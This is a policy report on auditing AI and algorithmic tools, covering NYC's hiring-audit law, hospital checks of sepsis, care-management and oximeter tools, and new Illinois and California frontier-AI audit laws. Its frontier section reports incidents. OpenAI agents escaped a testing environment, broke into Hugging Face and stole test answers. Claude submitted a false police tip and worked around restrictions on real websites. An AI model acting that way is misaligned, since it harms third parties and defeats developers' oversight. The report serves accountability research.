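Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers hire and pay the auditors who test their AI tools, as in ordinary commercial audits. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Auditors may not have a financial interest in the employer, but the audit fee doesn't count as one.

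The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. The city's law has no such threshold, so an employer can report a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

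Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people. Two companies can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, although most lease their tools from vendors. Neither employers nor their auditors usually have access to a vendor's training data or the inner workings of its product. Auditors may therefore examine the results of the same tool for many employers without anyone examining the tool itself.

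Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and see what the law had produced. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked everything the students found, then emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

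The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law did not cover its software, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them.

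The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports below 0.8. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in the audit industry thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that mark. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for a legally required audit and then declined to post it. Another employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 and later took it down.

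Employers have a financial reason to hide such results. The city's fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a poor ratio on a public website could help applicants bring a discrimination suit that could cost far more. Auditors in Gujarat falsified results to protect their clients, but in New York the client can keep even an honest report from the public, so paying auditors from a common fund would solve only part of the problem.

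Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 audits that were public by early November 2024. They found missing demographic data, unclear pooling of several employers' records and the use of test data instead of real applicants. The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports Wright's team studied, employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. Such ratios are unreliable when they come from one employer's small sample, but a central body could combine samples across employers.

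### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mostly on complaints and received few. Auditors from the Comptroller's office made test calls to the city's 311 help line, and 75% never reached the department. Operators told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even with a perfect help line, DCWP would have caught few problems, since candidates seldom know that software has scored them, let alone that its auditor made a mistake.

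DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including some involving the auditor's independence. DCWP had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office. DCWP took the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, because employers post audits on their own websites and the city keeps no register of them.

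DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints, seek technical advice and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to look for violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The largest gap in enforcement therefore remains, because an employer that posts nothing is the least likely to draw a complaint.

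In 2026 DCWP gained money, staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. In November the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. That warning concerns the department's work in general, and more staff would not by themselves stop employers from deciding that the hiring law doesn't cover them. Since January 2026 the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice that they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). New York City's law, by contrast, requires employers only to measure and disclose discrimination.

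### Rules that the evidence supports

The audited company should neither choose nor pay its auditor. Duflo and colleagues explain why making only one of these changes could fail. If a factory can still choose its auditor, a central fund would pay whichever one the factory finds most agreeable. If an assigned auditor has to negotiate the fee with the factory, the factory can offer too little for proper tests. The fee must also cover the work, although higher pay without checks would probably only have made the auditors richer.

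A second auditor should repeat a random sample of audits without warning, as the colleges did in Gujarat and as state teams once did in accredited hospitals. KPMG's use of the stolen inspection lists shows how much the surprise matters. Repeating an AI audit is harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions because the second auditor needs the same version of the model and the same records, so a law would have to make companies keep both.

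Coverage should depend on what a tool does rather than how the employer describes it. Wright and colleagues recommend that New York cover any system that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. They also want employers to file audits in a common format in one public place. The Comptroller's review supports central filing, since the city had to learn from outsiders which companies had posted audits. It would also make it easier to see when many employers were getting poor results from the same vendor's tool.

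A bad result needs a consequence, or the audited company has little reason to fix the problem. Gujarat's worst polluters cut their emissions because the regulator might shut them down. But a penalty for bad results also gives companies a reason not to file, and some of Gujarat's dirtiest factories apparently did not file reports. The penalty for missing an audit has to be worse than the penalty for a bad result, which is not the case in New York. An agency also has to look for missing reports without waiting for complaints.

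## Hospital AI tools: what local checks caught and missed

A hospital usually wants to know whether its sepsis alert works, because a bad one harms its own patients and may get it sued, whereas a New York employer may prefer not to know whether its hiring software is unfair. Hospitals also hold the records that would reveal a fault, and many have staff who can analyse them. They are therefore a favourable test of local review. Two federal decisions in 2026 leave more of the checking to hospitals.

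### What Washington handed over

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, so it needs no FDA review. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a clinician's decision. The clinician must also be able to review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the software. In guidance from 2022 the FDA read these conditions narrowly. It generally treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device, though software that gave a list of options would have been exempt.

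The FDA replaced that guidance in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the change as part of a drive to cut regulation. Much of the news coverage described it as a sharp loosening of the rules, but law firms that advise device makers mostly called it modest. Congress's four conditions still apply, and software for urgent decisions, where a doctor has no time to check the reasoning, still generally counts as a device.

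The law firms read the guidance as still requiring FDA review for sepsis alerts. But practice was already looser than the guidance. Hospitals had used sepsis scores built into their record software for years when the FDA authorized its first AI sepsis tool, made by Prenosis, in April 2024. A vendor that decides its tool is exempt files nothing with the agency, so the wording of the guidance matters less than whether the FDA looks for vendors that have decided wrongly. The agency is also still working out what to do about newer systems. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August on the "unique risks" of generative AI in patient care.

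The second decision is ONC's HTI-5 rule. ONC's certification program is voluntary for software makers, but nearly all general hospitals use certified software. Since January 2025, certified record software that comes with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post by a physician, lists what these facts cover, including who built and funded the tool, which patients it is meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from and how well it performs. Developers have also had to look for and reduce risks such as unreliable or unfair predictions. Both duties end on December 28.

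The model card covered only tools that the record software's developer supplied, so a hospital that added another company's product might get no card. Developers could also mark some facts as unavailable, including the results of tests on outside data, which a careful buyer would most want to see.

### ONC's reasons and the objections

ONC gave four reasons for the change when it proposed it in December 2025. It argued that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the information, and said it knew of no public evidence that anyone had ever looked at it. It also said that the expected benefits had not appeared, that certified developers thought it unfair that companies outside the certification program sold similar tools without these duties, and that developers would innovate more with less paperwork. The California Department of Justice (2026) disputed these reasons in a letter to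 the agency.

In the final rule, ONC also left the safety of algorithms to the FDA and to the federal rule against discrimination in health care. In the text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), HHS adds that lower barriers will bring more competitors into the market and give hospitals more choice. HHS expects savings of $1.55 billion, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Because that estimate covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the program's 60 criteria and revises seven, it does not show what the model cards cost.

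The claim that few clinicians read the cards is plausible, but the requirement was less than a year old when ONC proposed to drop it, which left little time to study whether it helped. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the subject opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to the people who buy and oversee a hospital's software. A committee deciding whether to turn on a model has reason to look up its training data, even if a doctor on a night shift does not.

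California also objected on legal grounds. The federal nondiscrimination rule requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to find out whether its decision tools use traits such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs. The hospital must still do this when its vendor loses the duty to supply that information. The state preferred that ONC improve the cards.

ONC accepted much the same argument about a different set of requirements. It had also proposed to remove all 13 of its privacy and security criteria, but it kept them after health care providers objected that they would have to check for themselves whether the software had these protections. Small and rural providers worried most, because they have the least power to write such features into a contract. In *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter, Gayed (2026) defends the different treatment on the grounds that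 the federal government should keep requiring security that buyers can't easily verify, while the market can decide how vendors explain their AI. But buyers can't easily verify what data a vendor used to train a model either, and rural hospitals that are too small to negotiate over encryption also lack the power to negotiate over training data.

The EHR Association (2026), the software makers' trade group, was pleased with several of the changes. Hospitals can still require the 31 facts in the purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again at each update. If large hospital systems insist, a vendor may find it simpler to give every customer the same information, which would also benefit small hospitals, but it would not be required to.

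### How many hospitals test their models

In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their record software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had higher profits, belonged to larger systems or built their own models.

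A federal survey for 2024 produced better figures, finding that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their records, up from 66% a year earlier. Of these hospitals, 82% reported checking it for accuracy, 74% checking it for bias, and 79% monitoring it after installation. The survey relied on hospitals' own answers, so a hospital that once compared a vendor's score with a few dozen charts may have answered the same way as one with a data science team.

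Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI in the 2024 survey. About 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, compared with 37% of independent ones. Lower adoption limits the harm for now, but the hospitals still to adopt these tools are mostly those with the fewest people to check them, and they will start after the federal duty to supply facts about the tools has ended.

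California's attorney general began asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022, before the model cards existed, so the answers give some idea of what happens without them. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' own assessments that the tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally couldn't see how vendors built their models, because vendors treated the details as trade secrets. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but had not checked whether doing so reduced bias or made it worse.

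When HHS invited comments on AI, the industry's replies included requests for help evaluating tools and for a single strategy across the department's agencies, Olsen (2026) reported in June in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*.

*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) suggests a minimum local check for radiology departments without data scientists. Before switching a tool on, the department would collect a representative set of its own past scans, compare the tool's output with the radiologists' readings or another accepted standard, and break down the results by scanner and care setting. Afterwards it would track how many alerts the tool raises and how often radiologists overrule it. Awais and Rehman compare the result to an antibiogram, the table in which a hospital records which antibiotics work against its local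 bacteria. The paper is an opinion piece and does not test the method.

They also explain its main weakness. Nobody can establish the correct diagnosis for every scan, so they suggest departments focus on cases where something looks wrong, such as those where the tool and the radiologist disagree. If both miss the same tumour, the case may never be checked.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, used about 405,000 patient records from three health systems to build a score that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic told customers that the score's accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

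In a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the score with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The score's accuracy was 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the software would have raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 cases, or two thirds. The score also flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom the hospital's doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

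Part of the gap arose because Epic's developers had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The score also used doctors' orders as inputs, including orders for antibiotics, so it could look accurate without telling doctors anything they didn't already suspect. A second Michigan study, published in 2024, measured this effect in about 77,000 patients. When the researchers counted scores from a patient's whole stay, the software ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

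Epic replied that the 2021 study had tested the score hypothetically, without the tuning a hospital should do before going live. The objection has some merit. Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the score's accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one system and was lower where more patients had sepsis or other serious illnesses. So every buyer got the same design fault, and local conditions made the score more or less accurate.

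Any hospital that used the score could have found the fault in its own records. Michigan did so without partners, although a single hospital will probably need partners in most cases when harms are rare. Its team could work alone because it tested whether the score identified patients who had sepsis, rather than waiting for extra deaths to appear, and all 38,455 stays contributed to that test. Testing accuracy locally can therefore expose a shared fault even when there are too few local injuries to reveal it.

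The study was published 20 months after its data ended. Epic overhauled the model more than a year after that, as the health news site STAT reported in October 2022. The finding reached other hospitals through a journal and the press, and no agency was responsible for telling them. Nobody counted how many hospitals switched the alert off.

Michigan had caught a different problem with the same software much faster, one that, like the invented lactate error, was hard to ignore. According to Samuel Finlayson and colleagues (2021), the hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020 because the arrival of COVID-19 patients had caused many false alarms.

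In the revised version, Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the score depend less on antibiotic orders, and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it also means they no longer use quite the same model, so a validation in Michigan is now weaker evidence about the version running in Ohio. A small hospital may also have too few sepsis cases to train the model well.

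### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Many hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for care management, in which nurses give extra attention to people with complicated illnesses. In a 2019 *Science* paper, Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3% for the program.

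Among patients at that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The software was predicting how much each patient's care would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, about $1,800 a year less in these records, so the software rated Black patients as healthier. The researchers calculated that removing the difference in illness would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

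The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so any hospital that checked its accuracy in the ordinary way, by comparing predicted with actual spending, would have approved it. To find the bias, someone had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that companies that make such software commonly predict cost, so a hospital that switched to a competitor might well have bought software with the same bias.

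The hospital had the data to find this itself, since its records included both the scores and the illnesses of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients. Outside researchers found it instead, years after such products had come into wide use. Most researchers could not have done so, because they would not have been given the scores.

One site's finding can reach others through the manufacturer. In this case, the researchers told the manufacturer, Optum, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and got the same result. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. When the researchers and Optum tried a model that predicted a mixture of health and cost, that excess fell by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, demanding action. Only Optum could repair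 the product for every buyer. It cooperated, but no rule required it to tell its customers.

A model card that plainly listed spending as the software's prediction target would have given a hospital committee a clue to the problem, but the committee would still have needed someone who knew that spending is a poor measure of illness.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much red and how much infrared light each pass through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the devices tend to overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. Sepsis scores and other models use pulse oximeter readings, though the devices themselves are not AI. The central regulator had reviewed the devices.

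In December 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues, also at the University of Michigan, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 10,789 oximeter readings, each paired with an arterial blood sample taken within minutes of it. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which doctors generally consider safe, the blood sample showed dangerously low oxygen, below 88%, in 11.7% of Black patients' measurements and 3.6% of white patients'. In records from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

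None of this should have been a surprise, because Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin had found in 1990 that large errors in oximeter readings were more than twice as common in Black intensive care patients as in white ones. Laboratory studies in 2005 and 2007 confirmed the problem. In 2013 the FDA still advised manufacturers to test a new oximeter on as few as ten healthy volunteers, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Two volunteers are too few to show a difference of this kind.

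Both the FDA and hospitals could have found the fault. The FDA received the manufacturers' test results and could have asked for more. Hospitals that sampled arterial blood had the device's reading and the blood test result in the same patient's chart, thousands of times. Each probably trusted the other, since hospitals had little reason to retest a device that the government had cleared, and the FDA saw no wave of complaints from hospitals. The study that changed opinion came thirty years after the first warning.

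The FDA issued a national safety warning in February 2021, about two months after the Michigan study, so the news could reach hospitals whose staff had never read the journal. Changing the standard took much longer. In January 2025 the agency proposed that manufacturers test at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones.

Companies still build and test their models on records that contain the old readings. If a hospital tests an AI tool against recorded oxygen levels, the tool passes because it and the test data contain the same error.

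### Medicare's prior-authorization pilot

In January 2026 CMS began WISeR, a pilot in six states. Doctors there who want to be sure that Medicare will pay for certain treatments must submit them for approval. Six companies use AI to help review the requests, and a clinician has to confirm any refusal. CMS pays the companies partly out of the money saved when treatments are refused, so a company earns more by rejecting more. That is a worse incentive than Gujarat's auditors had, but CMS watched the companies from the start.

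The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records and released a second set on October 27. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months. CMS did not announce the demands or the complaints, which concerned late decisions, denials that appeared to be wrong, and a website for doctors that was not ready when the pilot opened.

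In Texas the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%. Without their review, roughly 22% of all requests would have been wrongly refused. This doesn't prove that the software was faulty, because a cautious system may be designed to approve the easy requests and pass everything else to a person.

Doctors' offices could see their own late decisions, but an office in Texas could not tell whether Ohio had the same problem with a different company. CMS could compare all six, and it acted within three months, by far the fastest discovery of the four. But it did not share the finding, so the other people at risk, including patients in the pilot and private insurers that might buy from the same companies, learned of it only about seven months later, through a lawsuit.

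The lawsuit worked because federal agencies, unlike private hospitals, have to release records on request. If a private hospital's AI committee finds that a tool wrongly turned down half of its cases, the committee can keep the minutes confidential. The peer review laws that protected the committees judging Christopher Duntsch might help it do so.

### Making the checks routine

In the first three cases, one hospital's records were enough to expose a fault that many hospitals shared, so local checks can find more than the statistics of rare harm would suggest. But university researchers found all three faults, and two of the three studies came from the same university. Thousands of other hospitals had comparable data, but very few had staff with the time to investigate and a reason to publish the results.

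Several organizations are trying to make this kind of checking routine. In 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, introduced a voluntary certification for their use of AI. The certification grew out of guidance that the commission published in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. Under the guidance, a hospital should put named people in charge of its AI, protect patients' data, train staff, check tools for bias, monitor them in use, and report safety problems confidentially to an outside organization.

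Certification will probably help hospitals that have no AI committee and don't know where to begin, but it certifies the hospital and does not test the tool. A hospital could have done everything on this list in 2018 and still have used the cost-based algorithm, if its bias check had tested only whether the software predicted spending equally well for both groups. The hospitals most likely to seek a voluntary certificate already test their models. As with accreditation, somebody else would have to retest a sample of hospitals to learn what the certifiers miss. The reporting step may be the most valuable part, because it lets a hospital share a finding without writing a journal article.

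CHAI's founders also proposed a national network of laboratories that would test a vendor's model on records from many hospitals and publish the results, so that each buyer would not have to repeat the work. Such a laboratory could have run Michigan's test of the Epic score before hundreds of hospitals bought it. It would have caught the flaw in the care-management algorithm only if its staff had thought to compare the algorithm's scores with how sick patients were. Hospitals would still need to check their own scanners and laboratory feeds.

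CHAI's model card could replace part of what ONC is dropping. The California Department of Justice reports that CHAI put its cards to use in 36 health systems in 2025, including Kaiser Permanente. It also reports that about 90% of the more than 150 members who answered a survey rated transparency as important, though people who join a coalition for responsible AI are likely to give that answer. Vendors can decline to fill in CHAI's card, but they had to fill in ONC's to get certified.

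If vendors choose and pay the laboratory, shared testing will have the same weakness as Gujarat's old audits. Some Republicans in Congress have objected to CHAI because they fear that large technology companies and rich hospitals would use it to set rules that keep out smaller competitors. Current HHS officials have distanced themselves from the group, so its tests are unlikely to gain federal backing soon.

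Radiologists have gone furthest in pooling results without a government program. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry, according to Awais and Rehman, monitors how imaging tools perform in actual use. By comparing sites, such a registry can help a department tell whether a fault is local or in the model. Assess-AI covers only radiology, and it can't compel hospitals to take part or vendors to fix anything.

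ECRI, a nonprofit that has investigated faulty medical equipment for decades, is working with the FDA on monitoring AI. It already collects confidential reports of errors and near misses from hospitals, and it put AI at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2025. Hospitals are willing to talk to ECRI, and the FDA has the power to act. To find shared faults, they will also need to know which version of a tool each hospital runs and on how many patients.

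The response to a finding will depend on the January guidance. If ECRI's reports point to a fault in an FDA-regulated device, the agency can warn every user and press the manufacturer for a recall. If the fault is in software that Congress exempted, the FDA has no recall power over it, and each hospital that hears the warning has to decide whether to switch the software off.

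## Audits of frontier AI developers

A hospital warned about its sepsis alert can test the alert on its own patients and switch it off, but it can do much less about a fault in a general-purpose model underlying its vendor's software. The companies that train the most capable of these models, known as frontier developers, hold nearly all the evidence about them, including training records, pre-release test results, and logs of what the models did. They also use models internally that no customer has seen. A hospital or a state insurance department sees only the finished product, often inside another company's software.

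There are also very few frontier developers. Someone could combine records from the 200 hospitals with the same faulty alert, and a curious doctor at any of them might have looked into it. A frontier developer's logs are in one place, so a single auditor who can read them may see the whole pattern. Adding auditors who can't read them may reveal nothing. Access therefore matters more here than pooling records, and outsiders get access only if the developer agrees or a law compels it.

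### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, roughly five a minute. The agents were stealing the answers to their test instead of solving the tasks. Representative Houchin's remark in July about a system breaking out of its developer's testing environment probably referred to this attack.

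Both companies had evidence of the attack, OpenAI in its agents' logs and Hugging Face on its own servers. Hugging Face noticed first and had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realized, at least a week after the first problematic behavior, that its own models were responsible. OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that it did not know what its agents were doing during the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

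Once OpenAI investigated, it could follow the agents to places that Hugging Face couldn't see. It disclosed that credentials on four other platforms had also been compromised. OpenAI described the attack at a security conference on August 5 and published its 37-page report three weeks later. California's law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the law covers only "critical safety incidents", defined narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

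OpenAI also asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to conduct an outside inquiry. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices answering seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The inquiry covered only July 7 to 13, while OpenAI's report also covered the time before the attack and the days after it. The public must therefore rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how it prepared its tests and how it responded.

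The researchers still produced 91 pages, so a short inquiry with limited access can be informative. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its models, and relied on a model from the same family as the one in the attack. Few outside auditors could have paid that much. A related model may also share blind spots with the model it investigates, since Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to make more similar mistakes. METR has since urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

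### A false tip in Philadelphia

In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed it on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), along with other unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites, some run by U.S. government agencies. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

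The police had the tip from the start, but they could not tell from it that an AI had sent it during a company's work. Anthropic had the records that could show this. Anthropic took about two months to find the tip and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic seems to have been the first to understand what had happened, whereas in the Hugging Face case the victim raised the alarm. A break-in gives its victim a reason to investigate that one more piece of spam does not.

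The operator of each website that Claude visited could see at most the odd visits to that site. Only Anthropic could see that these were instances of one problem. The sepsis alert had a similar design fault, but here the developer has the full record from the beginning and only has to search it. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and called the impact of the incidents minimal. That is fair for a tip that landed in spam, but if detectives had believed it, they could have pursued an innocent person.

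No auditor or government agency found either problem. Two incidents are too few to show how often developers miss their models' actions, and the public mostly learns about incidents that a victim reports or a developer chooses to disclose. Goyal and colleagues also mention a breach of Australian government websites by OpenAI's agents.

### Illinois requires an audit

On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law requiring outside audits of frontier developers. It had passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law begins to take effect.

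The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must also address the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that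 a model gets around oversight.

Every year the company must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied and to assess its internal controls. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of whatever the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to read these on company premises and forbid notes or copies.

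That right of access is the law's most important contribution, because no private auditor could demand it before. But the law grants access to materials and does not specify whether the auditor may run tests on the models. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company performed the tests in its framework without being able to check the results.

The company also largely sets the standard it is audited against. The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, such as the thresholds for deciding that a model is dangerous, but the company chooses those thresholds. A company could therefore get a clean report by following a vague framework. Public pressure may discourage this, since anyone can read and compare the frameworks. The auditor must also describe its methods and any material departures from the law's requirements.

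Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but it does not approve auditors or list who qualifies. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", an idea borrowed from accounting, where professional bodies spent decades writing such standards. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column for accountants, complains that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". Some organizations have the technical skills, as METR's inquiry at OpenAI suggests. But auditors don't yet have a settled method to apply, and CDT warns that it is hard to design AI tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know.

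The state sees less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. The company decides what to remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must describe the kind of material removed, explain why, and keep the full report. No second auditor has to repeat any of the work, so the state has no equivalent of the repeat measurements that exposed Gujarat's auditors or the repeat inspections that exposed the hospital accreditors.

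Only the attorney general can sue under Illinois's AI safety law, according to a law firm's analysis, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the largest developers earn many times more than that. Companies with a reputation to protect may fear the published report more than the fine.

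### Whether the Illinois law would have caught the incidents

Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's definition of a critical safety incident is nearly as narrow as California's. It covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The false tip in Philadelphia clearly would not have counted. The attack on Hugging Face might have counted as a model deceiving its developer, but OpenAI's lawyers could have argued otherwise. In any case, the 72 hours begin only when the company learns what has happened, and OpenAI took at least a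 week to learn that.

An annual audit is too slow to interrupt an attack that lasts two and a half days, but it could find beforehand that a company has no reliable way of noticing when its agents access external systems. The law supports that kind of check because it requires the framework to cover internal use and models that get around oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, although they may propose a different schedule.

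The law does little to help developers learn from each other's findings. Starting in January 2029, the state will publish a yearly report of anonymized, combined information about incidents. Officials may also pass individual reports to the federal government, but the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. If one company finds that its agents can escape a common type of test environment, the other companies may have to learn about it from the press.

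### California approves auditors but doesn't require them

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on September 9, 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. The laws partly answer the question of who is qualified to be an auditor, which Illinois left open.

SB 813 creates the official label of independent verification organization (IVO). According to the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designating an auditor as an IVO and the procedures for withdrawing the designation by January 1, 2028. The first IVOs may come later, since this is the deadline for the criteria. The criteria must consider technical staff, methods and conflicts of interest. An IVO can accept payment from the company it assesses at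 reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings.

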